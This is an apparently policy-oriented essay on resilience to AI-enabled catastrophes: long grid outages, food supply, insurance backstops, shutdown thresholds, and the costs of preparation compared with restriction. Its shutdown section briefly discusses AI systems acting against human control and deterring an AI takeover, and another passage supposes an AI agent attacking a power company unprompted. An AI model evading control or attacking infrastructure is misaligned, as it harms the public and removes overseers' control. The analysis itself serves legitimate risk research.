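Staff can run short too, as people get tired or leave to look after their families or move somewhere that still has power. Suppose a grid operator has 50 repair crews and 1,500 crew-days of work, which would take 30 days if every crew stayed. If 2% of the remaining crews leave each day, the work takes 46 days. If 4% leave each day, the operator runs out of crews with about five-sixths of the work done and needs outside help to finish. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why feeding and housing repair crews can matter as much as buying equipment.

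Damaged equipment can make the wait much longer. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) notes that large power transformers are often custom-built and take 12 to 24 months to produce. Most cyberattacks leave such equipment intact, but some can damage it. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator in a test by sending it harmful commands.

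### From electricity to food

In *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018), the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, considered a blackout that lasts weeks or months, covers several states and affects tens of millions of people. Utilities normally borrow crews from their neighbours after a storm, but in such a blackout the neighbours would need their own crews. The council concluded that existing national plans would be inadequate. As Matthews notes, it warned of disruption to water, communications, transport, banking, fuel distribution and healthcare.

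Water is one of the first services to fail in a power cut, because treatment works and pumps need electricity. Sewage pumps stop too, and once pressure drops in the water pipes, dirty water can seep in. Tankers are a poor substitute, because supplying 500,000 people with four litres each, enough for little more than drinking, takes about 67 loads from a 30,000-litre tanker every day.

The tankers and the water company's generators need diesel, and a depot without electricity cannot pump it. Payments fail at about the same time. Drivers cannot buy fuel because card terminals and cash machines have stopped working, and employers may be unable to pay them. Shops then run short of food even if warehouses are full, because deliveries depend on fuel, drivers and the computer systems that track orders.

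The chain is a loop, because the crews repairing the grid also need water, fuel and food. A planner can look for the cheapest place to break it. Florida law requires fuel depots to be able to load tankers on backup power for at least 72 hours. In an outage of months, a depot with its own generator can keep running past those three days because it stores the fuel the generator needs.

The council also recommended "community enclaves", places where a community keeps power, water, food, medical care and communications available together, so that people nearby can stay in their homes. This is a sensible way to use a small number of generators, but local officials would have to decide which neighbourhoods get an enclave, and people who cannot travel may be unable to reach one. The council based its conclusions largely on expert judgement because no American blackout has been both that long and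 that widespread.

### Growing food without industry

If electricity failed worldwide, the next problem would be the harvest. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how far crop yields would fall. Some of them work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies food supply after global catastrophes. The team used maps of current farming to fit a statistical model relating yields to climate, soil and farming inputs (fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery). They then reduced the farming inputs in the model and calculated the new yields.

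They assume that in the first year farmers still have fuel for their machines, but only about an eighth of their usual nitrogen fertiliser and no electrically pumped irrigation. After that, farmers have no fuel, artificial fertiliser or pesticides, and rely on cattle for ploughing and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
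| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

These four crops supply 57% of the calories in the human diet. Whether people would starve depends heavily on what happens to the rest of the harvest. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people directly eat 55% of the calories in the world's crops. Animals eat 36%, but only about 4 percentage points of that return to people as meat, milk and eggs. The remaining 9% goes to biofuel and other industrial uses.

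If all crop harvests fell by 45% and the same share still went to animal feed and other non-food uses, people would get 45% fewer calories from crops. Eating the entire remaining harvest would instead give them about 93% of the calories they get from crops now. That would require slaughtering most livestock early, as Moersdorf and colleagues assume, and moving grain from countries with a surplus to countries without one. Moving the grain may be harder, because the countries with a surplus would also fear running out.

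Some of the model's assumptions are optimistic. It estimates that 147 million tonnes of diesel (oil equivalent) would be available, while farms need 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. If generators, lorries and ships used more than a quarter of the diesel, farmers would not have enough for the first year. The model also leaves out modern seed varieties, and Moersdorf and colleagues think it underestimates the losses as a result. It also predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which suggests that some of the relationships it uses are not causal.

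The losses would be uneven. Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75% of their yields, while the average loss in Africa would be about 26%, because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs. A small fall in yield can still be disastrous for a country that imports much of its grain. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* defines a catastrophic food failure by whether shortages overwhelm governments and companies, which is a better test than the size of the harvest.

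### What anyone has tested

No one has tested how much a country's farmers could grow without industry, but there is some physical evidence. At Rothamsted in England, researchers have grown wheat on one plot without fertiliser or manure since 1843. It yields about a tonne per hectare, while well-fertilised plots beside it yield eight or more. That loss is larger than the 75% in the worst parts of the model's map. However, the plot has been losing nutrients for well over a century, so losses should be smaller in a farm's first few years without fertiliser.

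Cuba lost most of its Soviet oil and fertiliser around 1990. Manuel Franco and colleagues reported in 2007 that food available per person fell from about 2,900 calories a day in 1988 to about 1,860 in 1993. Farmers went back to oxen, the government rationed food, and many people lost weight, but there was no mass famine. Cuba's experience shows that a country can adapt to a severe shortage of inputs, but not that it could manage without them, because Cuba still had imports and some electricity.

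*Resilient Foods for Preventing Global Famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews other ways to keep people fed, including trade and foods that producers could scale up quickly. One such food is single-cell protein, which factories make by growing microbes on natural gas or hydrogen. Companies already sell it, so the basic process works, but no one has tested how long it would take to build enough factories in an emergency.

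*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could live on industrial food, such as single-cell protein, if farming stopped completely. It finds this feasible with some advance warning, although single-cell protein is not a complete diet and producers would also have to scale up other foods or supplements. The factories that make this food need electricity. They would help if a disease killed the crops while the grid kept working, but would do little in a long blackout. A planner worried about a cyberattack should therefore put more money into grain stores, hand tools, seed and farmers who know how to use draught animals. Gruetzemacher writes that no state has yet acted on the food research.

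### Medicines, payments and a working government

Medicines can run short far from the disaster. Factories in Puerto Rico made much of the small-bag saline that American hospitals use to give drugs, and after Hurricane Maria, hospitals on the mainland rationed it for months. Finland requires drug makers and importers to store 3 to 10 months' normal use of many important medicines. Few other arrangements anywhere cover a long enough period. But the Finnish regulator can let a company go below the required amount when supplies are already short, so the reserve may be smallest when the country most needs it.

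Sweden's central bank and the payments industry set a July 2026 deadline for enabling people to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during data outages of up to seven days. The terminals would still need electricity, and somebody would have to bear the loss if a customer turned out to have no money. For longer outages, shops would need cash, paper records of debts, or rations that people do not have to pay for at the time.

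Continuity of government means keeping lawful authority and essential public functions going after a disaster has killed leaders or made their offices unusable. US federal agencies must plan to resume essential functions within 12 hours and sustain them for up to 30 days. A three-month blackout would last longer than those plans cover. Replacing elected leaders can also take longer than 30 days. If more than 100 seats in the House of Representatives fell vacant, the law allows 49 days for special elections, which would be difficult to hold without power.

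Gruetzemacher doubts that continuity plans would work in a national disaster, since governments prepare them under political constraints and the public cannot see how good they are. He also argues that officials should judge recovery by more than its speed. For example, a recovery would be poor if the government restored electricity quickly but kept its emergency authority permanently.

### Who pays

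Insurance works well when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a year. Their insurer can expect about 100 claims, or £100 million, and in nearly every year the total will be below £130 million. Now suppose the 1% chance is of a single cyberattack that hits all 10,000 companies at once. The average loss is still £100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £10 billion in a year with an attack. It would need to hold about £9.9 billion more in reserve. If holding that money cost 5% a year, premiums would have to be roughly six times as high.

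Insurers exclude many of the losses from a long outage of essential services because few customers would pay the premiums needed to cover them. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Many cyber policies also exclude failures of the power grid or the internet. Companies with these policies are covered for an ordinary break-in but not for a long loss of essential services.

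Governments can cover risks that insurers won't. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism, and Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002.

1. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses that buy certain kinds of insurance.
2. After an attack, the Treasury secretary decides whether to certify it as terrorism.
3. If insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year, each insurer pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in those kinds of insurance.
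4. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, until the total reaches $100 billion.
5. The government can recover some or all of its money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million. The 2019 renewal of the programme runs to the end of 2027.

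The programme can cover cyberattacks, but only if they meet the law's definition of terrorism, which requires an act by people who want to coerce the public or influence the government. An attack by a criminal gang that only wanted a ransom would probably not qualify, and neither would a faulty update or an attack on a power company by an AI agent acting without instructions. The Treasury certified no attacks in the programme's first two decades, so nobody knows how quickly the money would arrive.

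In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Treasury and CISA assess whether catastrophic cyber losses need a federal insurance response. The Treasury said in 2023 that the idea deserved further work. In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed that the government insure AI developers against catastrophic losses and charge them fees based on the risk their systems pose. By late 2026 there was no public sign that Congress had enacted either kind of scheme.

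A government backstop for cyber or AI losses would mainly help by keeping suppliers and employers solvent until there is work for them again. It could not make power transformers arrive sooner. It would also carry the familiar risk that companies expecting the government to pay would spend less on security, which is a good reason to make cover depend on measures such as tested backups.

### Does resilience make a shutdown too easy?

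Preparing for a long outage also makes leaders more willing to cause one deliberately, because they expect the country to survive the shutdown. Gruetzemacher limits this argument to AI systems working against human control, since circuit-breakers for accidents trip automatically. He also thinks a credible threat of shutdown could deter an AI system from trying to take control.

The deterrence claim is speculative. It assumes a system that weighs the risk of failure, and Gruetzemacher himself says a system that expects developers to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. The claim about leaders is more plausible. He suggests that the damage needed to justify a shutdown should roughly equal the damage the shutdown would do, so preparation that makes shutdowns less damaging lowers the threshold for ordering one.

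The main counter-argument is that resilience, by lowering the cost of shutdowns, may lead officials to use them too readily. In the earlier invented example, officials needed an 80% chance of catastrophe to justify a £40 billion power shutdown that had an even chance of preventing a £100 billion loss. If resilience halves the cost to £20 billion, the threshold falls to 40%. Suppose officials face five alarms over the years, and put the chance of catastrophe at 85% for one and 50% for each of the others.

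| | Unprepared country | Prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns ordered | 1 | 5 |
| Total cost of the shutdowns | £40 billion | £100 billion |
| Expected benefit after that cost | £2.5 billion | £42.5 billion |
| The same, if the four lesser alarms really had a 30% chance | £2.5 billion | £2.5 billion |

The prepared country suffers more total harm from shutdowns but is far better off overall, as long as its officials judge the alarms correctly. If they overestimate the four lesser alarms, the entire gain disappears, even before counting the cost of preparation. They could also underestimate the harm from shutdowns, for instance by overlooking people who depend on medical equipment at home.

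The counter-argument is therefore a better reason to improve the evidence and oversee officials than to leave a country fragile. Legislators can require a prompt independent review of every shutdown, including those that officials believe succeeded. Fragility would make officials hesitate in real emergencies as well as false alarms, and it would not help people through a blackout that an attacker caused.

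### The chance that a catastrophe stays recoverable

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats recovery after a catastrophe separately from prevention. By its definition, a catastrophe can be recoverable if people survive, enough of civilisation remains or can be rebuilt, and people keep or can regain meaningful control over their future. Recovery does not require rebuilding the same institutions or technologies.

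If a catastrophe happens, the chance that it stays recoverable is r/(r + u), where r is the probability over some period of a catastrophe that meets this definition and u is the probability of one that doesn't. This assumes that at most one catastrophe can happen in that period.

| Situation | Recoverable | Unrecoverable | Share recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Prevention reduces both | 1% | 0.8% | about 56% |
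| Preparation makes half of the unrecoverable ones recoverable | 9.5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Recoverable catastrophes become more common | 19% | 1% | 95% |

In the second row, both risks have fallen and the total has dropped from 10% to 1.8%. The share looks much worse, though, because it fell when prevention removed far more of the recoverable catastrophes than the unrecoverable ones. The last two rows have the same share, although one country halved its risk of permanent ruin and the other more than doubled its risk of a disaster.

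The ratio alone is therefore a poor target, since a government could raise it by neglecting floods and blackouts. It is useful for comparing measures that act only after a catastrophe has begun, such as grain stores, because these leave the total probability unchanged. For other measures, planners should estimate the probabilities of recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes separately. The estimate for unrecoverable catastrophes will always be weaker, because humanity has no record of one.

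### Learning from the event

Investigators need to start while engineers are still restoring services. According to Matthews, CISA warned in 2022 that confusion in the first two days after a cyberattack can lead to lost forensic evidence. Someone outside the repair team should have the job of saving records and asking staff what they saw.

The US National Transportation Safety Board is a good model for investigations after a long outage. It is independent of the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It publishes its findings and, although it cannot force anyone to act on its recommendations, it keeps a public record of whether each recipient has done so.

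Investigators can lose their independence more easily in a newer field. The US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, and the board sharply criticised Microsoft's security in a 2024 report. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. An investigator of AI incidents would need a legal basis that a minister cannot remove so easily, and the right to demand records from developers.

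Recommendations made after a disaster may not prevent another if nobody makes sure they are carried out, as happened in Texas. After a freeze caused blackouts there in February 2011, federal regulators investigated and recommended that power stations and gas producers protect their equipment against cold. Most of these protections remained voluntary. In February 2021, a worse freeze disabled many of the same kinds of equipment. Grid operators then cut electricity to some gas facilities that supplied the power stations, leaving the stations with even less fuel. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Later that year, the Texas legislature made winter protection compulsory for power stations.

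## Preparation and innovation: costs, conflicts and shared gains

Texas power station operators now pay for winter protection every year, although their plants need it only in a hard freeze. Preparing for AI-enabled harms also costs money in ordinary years, and some measures slow people who want to use AI for good purposes. A government ban on a model, for example, stops everyone who would have used it well. Other measures, such as drilling hospital staff on paper forms, don't slow AI developers, and some make a new technology easier to adopt.

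### How preparation can slow innovation

The simplest burden is direct cost. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that a filter designed to stop its models from helping with dangerous weapons increased the computing needed to run them by 23.7%. A redesigned filter, described in January 2026, added only about 1%. The first estimate of a safeguard's cost can be far too high because it is made before engineers have tried to reduce that cost.

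Delays in approval can also be expensive. In a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices in the United States, Ariel Stern found that the first company to introduce a new kind of device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the next company. Technical novelty explained little of the difference. Approval was faster once the regulator published clear guidelines, which suggests AI regulators could shorten some delays without lowering their standards.

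Rules with high fixed costs also favour large firms. Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied websites after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and the market for those suppliers had become 17% more concentrated. The GDPR is not an emergency measure, but AI safety rules could also concentrate their market if only the largest developers can afford to comply.

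Lost benefits are the hardest burden to see. Germany closed many of its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident and replaced much of their output with fossil fuels. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and that the cost of this harm was well above the value of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste. Restrictions on AI can also deprive people of benefits. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of viruses to stop a terrorist could hinder students and scientists who fight disease.

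### How it can help

Preparation can protect the public trust that a new product needs. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Over roughly the same period its rival Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week to more than 250,000. We can't tell from two companies how much of that growth came from trust, but Cruise's case shows that handling an incident badly can seriously harm a company.

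A second benefit is fewer losses. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that multi-factor login reduced the risk of an attacker taking over an account by more than 99%. Microsoft sells this kind of protection, but even a much smaller reduction would make it safer for a company to put a new service online.

Defensive products are also innovations. Fuzzers, for example, are programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. By August 2023, Google's free fuzzing service had helped find and fix more than 10,000 security flaws in about 1,000 open-source projects.

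### Wildavsky's case for learning from error

Several of the costs above come from trying to prevent harms that nobody has yet seen. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies do too much of this. His chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority predicts and prevents dangers before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear and learning to bounce back. Forbidding the sale of certain drugs is an example of anticipation, while an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases is an example of resilience.

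This sense of resilience is narrower than the one emergency planners use, which includes resisting a shock. Wildavsky's contrast between anticipation and resilience is still useful because the two strategies require different knowledge. To anticipate well, officials have to know what will happen, when, and how much of which remedy to apply, and then act on that knowledge. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, explains that Wildavsky prefers resilience unless both the danger and the remedy are well understood. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its software and has the fix should install it. If it knows only that attackers will improve, it is better off with backups and practised staff.

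Wildavsky also argued that officials should judge a policy by its net benefit rather than by whether it avoids all harm. Trying new things causes accidents, but it also produces the wealth and knowledge that make later accidents less deadly. The long-run evidence supports him, since people live much longer in rich societies than in poor ones. The evidence is weaker for any particular risk today. Martin Katzman noted in his 1988 review of *Searching for Safety* that people lived longer in relatively poor Utah than in wealthier Nevada.

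Short also argues that adding up benefits and harms for a whole society ignores whether the people who suffer from an experiment are the ones who gain from it. He points out that trial and error works best when failures stay small, which they may not in tightly coupled systems. He adds that some of the health gains Wildavsky credits to risk-taking probably depended on governments monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation.

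Many measures in emergency plans fall between the two strategies. A government that stockpiles respirators has anticipated an airborne disease, but it does not need to know which disease or who will start it. Such measures require much less forecasting than a ban on a particular model does.

### When there is no second try

A society can learn from an error only if it survives it. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, observes that people learned to cope with danger through repeated experience of accidents, epidemics and wars. Nobody can learn this way from human extinction. Wildavsky himself accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

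Most severe harms leave a society able to learn from them. An epidemic is irreversible for those it kills, but the survivors can prepare better for the next one. The case against trial and error is therefore strongest for extinction or a permanent loss of control, and weaker for a cyberattack on a water company. A society could also learn from a disaster that killed millions, but the harm would far outweigh the value of the lesson.

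*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes that regulators facing irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood buy an "option" by giving something up now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A developer that delays an open release buys such an option, because publishing a model's weights is irreversible.

Suppose an open release is worth 100 if the model is safe, but there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and causes 1,000 in damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45. Waiting a year for tests reduces the value of a safe release to 80. If the tests reliably identify a dangerous model, waiting is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76. If they can't identify one and the developer releases the model anyway, waiting is worth 76 − 50 = 26. With these invented numbers, the tests have to catch at least 38% of dangerous models to justify the delay.

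The same reasoning can count against a delay. If a model could help to cure a disease, the deaths during the year of testing are also irreversible. Regulators who want to delay to keep their options open should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn in that time.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, apply an argument like Wildavsky's to AI. They worry about government measures that act on predicted harms, restrict people who did not cause them, and bypass the normal legislative process. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification they think it needs.

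Their main practical argument is that restricting access to AI depends on a single barrier. Nuclear controls work partly because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the techniques for building AI are widely known, so one discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions and leave an unprepared society exposed. Resilience spreads the defence across many organisations and avoids the damage that controls can do to useful technology. In the 1990s, for example, the US government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. After it relaxed the controls, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

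Kapoor and Narayanan also cite fuzzers as a precedent. These tools have long been far better than unaided humans at finding certain flaws, and anyone could download them, yet they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems and more funding for the work. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because fuzzers only find flaws, while the models in AISI's tests carried out whole intrusions. Small hospitals also lack the staff who made fuzzing work for large software companies.

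The two authors accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the transition will not be smooth. They blame politics for underinvestment in resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This political difficulty also weakens their position, because a plan that depends on better government may arrive late.

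### Toner's adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner shares their doubts about lasting restrictions but gives short delays a larger role. Governments can keep track of the few companies that train the world's best model because the cost of doing so keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any fixed ability keeps falling. An ability that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later, so a permanent ban would have to cover more and more people.

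Toner calls the time between these two points an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She would lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

If an ability spreads 6 months after the release of the first model that has it, and the defence takes 18 months from that release to put in place, society is exposed for 12 months. This table shows what three measures would contribute, counting months from that release.

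| Measure | Ability has spread | Defence is in place | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Delay open models by 3 months | Month 9 | Month 18 | 9 months |
| Staged access: defenders get the first model 2 months before release | Month 6 | Month 16 | 10 months |
| Put the defence in place in 12 months | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| All three | Month 9 | Month 10 | 1 month |

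Earlier forecasting could close the last month of the gap. If defenders started work four months before release instead of two, the defence would be in place by month 8.

Looking only at the length of the gap understates the value of a delay. If defenders protect hospitals at a steady rate over 18 months and the ability spreads at month 6, two-thirds of hospitals are still unprotected at that point, and exposure averages four months across all hospitals. A three-month delay shortens the gap by a quarter, from 12 months to nine, but cuts average exposure by 44%, from four months to two and a quarter, because it removes the period when most hospitals are unprotected. Protecting the most important hospitals first would help further.

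A six-month lag is a reasonable assumption for 2026, since it falls within both the *Singapore Consensus* range of 3 to 12 months and AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. If a defence takes 18 months, a 3-month lag leaves a gap of 15 months and a 12-month lag leaves a gap of 6. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, so the lag may have shrunk, although these estimates measure different things.

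The buffer can also be shorter than the lag, because attackers who can get past the first model's safeguards have the ability from the day it is released. A delay in open releases works only if every capable developer observes it, because one downloadable copy is enough to spread the ability. Toner does not claim that her strategy would be sufficient if AI advanced very fast or several threats arrived together, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

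### When defence cannot catch up

Some people want to withhold dangerous AI abilities indefinitely. Toner attributes the clearest version of this view to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments to track advanced chips, companies to guard their models' weights, and developers to build in safeguards that stop models from helping terrorists.

The best argument for withholding is that more money cannot speed up the development of every defence. Vaccine trials, for example, have to wait for immunity to develop. If an ability spreads in six months and the defence takes five years, faster deployment will not close the gap. An attacker may also need to succeed only once. Righetti estimated the cost of AI's help to lone biological attackers at around $100 billion a year, so a six-month delay that removed all of this added risk would be worth about $50 billion, even if the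 ability spread immediately afterwards.

Toner's point about falling costs is a good argument against an indefinite ban, but it does not rule out a temporary one. The burden of a restriction also depends on what a developer withholds. Withholding an entire general-purpose model affects everyone, while refusing detailed help with making a dangerous virus affects a small number of legitimate researchers, who could apply for access.

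Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which developers release models more openly as they demonstrate that the risks are manageable. This approach needs a common standard, because one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The approach also links the three positions, because a release that is reckless when hospitals have no defences may be acceptable once they do. Bernardi and colleagues likewise argue that a society that adapts can benefit more from open models.

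For cyberattacks, a short delay combined with fast repairs looks best, since defenders can use the same models to find flaws. The case for withholding is stronger for biological weapons because the defences are slower and a single failure could kill far more people.

### Can a careful country win the race?

Some governments fear that any time spent on safety will let a rival get ahead. Jackson argues that being first matters less than the benefits a country has left after the cost of its accidents. He compares AI competition to a sprint to develop advanced AI followed by a marathon to benefit from it. A country that finishes the sprint second can overtake the winner in the marathon if its accidents cost 5% less. He notes that the US and Chinese AI strategies both include measures against risk, but neither treats good risk management as a source of national advantage.

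A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year. The winner loses 95 a year to accidents, leaving it with 5, while the runner-up loses 90.25, leaving it with 9.75. If the winner starts five years earlier, it is 25 ahead when the runner-up starts, and the runner-up overtakes it a little over five years later.

The result depends mainly on accident losses being almost as large as the benefits. If the winner loses only 20 a year to accidents, it keeps 80 and the runner-up keeps 81. The winner's five-year lead is then 400, and the runner-up, gaining 1 a year, needs 400 years to catch up.

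Jackson also assumes that both countries eventually get similar benefits, that the winner's monopoly ends and that accident costs stay constant. If the winner used its AI to build better AI, its lead could keep growing. If the winner learned from its accidents, the runner-up's advantage could disappear. The example also leaves out the cost of resilience. With the first set of numbers, the runner-up would lose its whole advantage if resilience cost it more than 4.75 a year. As in his four futures, Jackson leaves out the extremes of abundance and extinction.

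His argument is therefore a good reason to buy cheap protection, but it does not show that the more careful country will usually win. In practice, a company may also hesitate to protect itself if a careless supplier could still bring it down. Jackson suggests that businesses agree on protection together, or that governments lead.

### Developing defences first

Governments can also influence which technologies arrive first. Differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and, where possible, slowing those that increase it. In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues described three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies, such as a filter on an AI model, make a risky product safer. Defensive technologies, such as an air filter in an epidemic, reduce the harm that another product can do. Substitutes, such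 as a vaccine that a factory can make without growing the live virus, provide a similar benefit with less danger.

Defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", is a related idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2023 he argued for faster progress on technologies that favour defence, preferably ones that people can use without relying on a central authority. The idea emphasises building defences rather than slowing anything down, so it appeals to people who distrust both AI companies and governments.

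Technologies are difficult to sort into offensive and defensive. An air filter is almost purely defensive, but a model that finds software flaws can help either side. Funders can ask who would benefit if everyone had the technology tomorrow. By that test, a flaw-finding model may favour attackers, but the same model paired with a service that repairs hospitals' software favours defenders.

Companies tend to underinvest in defences because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for them. Governments can help by promising, before a product exists, to buy it. In 2009, donors backed such a promise with $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Michael Kremer and colleagues reported in 2020 that the vaccines had saved an estimated 700,000 lives, although they had no good way to tell how many of those the promise itself had saved.

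### Planning for beneficial uses

A plan for a beneficial future needs as much detail as a plan for a blackout. Officials have to know who could use a technology, what obstacles they face and who would gain.

AI for breast cancer screening is a good example because researchers have tested it. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening, without a significant increase in false alarms. It also cut radiologists' scan-reading work by 44%. Much of that saving came from scans that two radiologists would normally have read, so a country where only one radiologist reads each scan would save less. A country without scanners or doctors to treat the cancers would gain very little from the software.

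Planners can estimate the reach of such a tool by multiplying the shares of people who get past each obstacle. Suppose it could help a million patients. If 60% attend hospitals with suitable equipment, half of those hospitals can pay for it, and staff use it for 40% of eligible patients, it reaches 120,000 people. Persuading staff to use it for 80% would add 120,000 more. That may require training, clear rules on who is responsible for mistakes, or software that works with existing records, but no new AI.

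Adopting AI can also weaken the skills people need when it fails. A 2025 study of Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that after doctors began using AI in some colonoscopies, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. Clinics can guard against this by having doctors regularly work without AI, giving up a little of its benefit to protect patients during an outage.

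A hospital that saves 44% of its scan-reading time could screen more women, shorten waiting times or employ fewer radiologists, so patients do not automatically benefit. A government that pays for the software can require wider screening in the contract. Jackson adds that countries which help displaced workers may avoid unrest that would otherwise reduce everyone's gains.

The people who bear the losses from a technology also need a share of its gains. Katzman notes that useful technologies are least acceptable when the losses fall on a few victims. In 1986, when lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the US market, Congress created a fund that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A small tax on each dose pays for it. A similar fund for AI accidents could help victims quickly, although it would be harder to decide which injuries an AI system had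 caused.

### Does better protection encourage more risk?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. Jackson gives some reason to worry about it with AI, saying that resilience would support countries racing towards more advanced systems.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether protection encourages risk-taking. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found that seat belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence of this effect. Banks do seem to take more risks when protected. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries and found that government deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak.

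A likely reason for the difference is that a reckless driver may still die, while a bank's owners keep the profits from risky loans and leave some of the losses to others. AI developers are more like the bank's owners, because they would earn most of the profit from releasing a model early, while hospitals and water companies would pay for much of the damage.

Preparation can reduce total harm even if it leads developers to take more risks. Suppose AI causes ten accidents a year, each costing £100 million, and preparation halves the cost of each. If developers respond by moving faster and accidents rise to 15 a year, the yearly cost still falls from £1 billion to £750 million. But suppose there is also a 0.1% yearly chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe whose cost preparation does not reduce, and faster development raises this chance to 0.15%. The expected yearly cost of catastrophe rises from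 £1 billion to £1.5 billion, so the total rises from £2 billion to £2.25 billion. Moral hazard is therefore most serious when preparation reduces the harm from small accidents but not from the largest ones.

Governments can reduce it by attaching conditions to their help. US federal flood insurance is available only in communities that adopt building rules for flood-prone land, and the government estimates that buildings meeting its standards suffer about 80% less flood damage a year. Governments could likewise require an AI developer to report incidents, accept outside testing and pay risk-based fees before it receives public insurance or limits on its liability.

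Conditions on government help work only if someone checks that they are met and the government is willing to withdraw the help. It is hard for a government to promise this when the company's failure would disrupt essential services. Governments should attach the conditions to benefits for developers, not to protection for the public. Leaving a hospital without backups would do little to restrain an AI company, because the patients would bear most of the loss.
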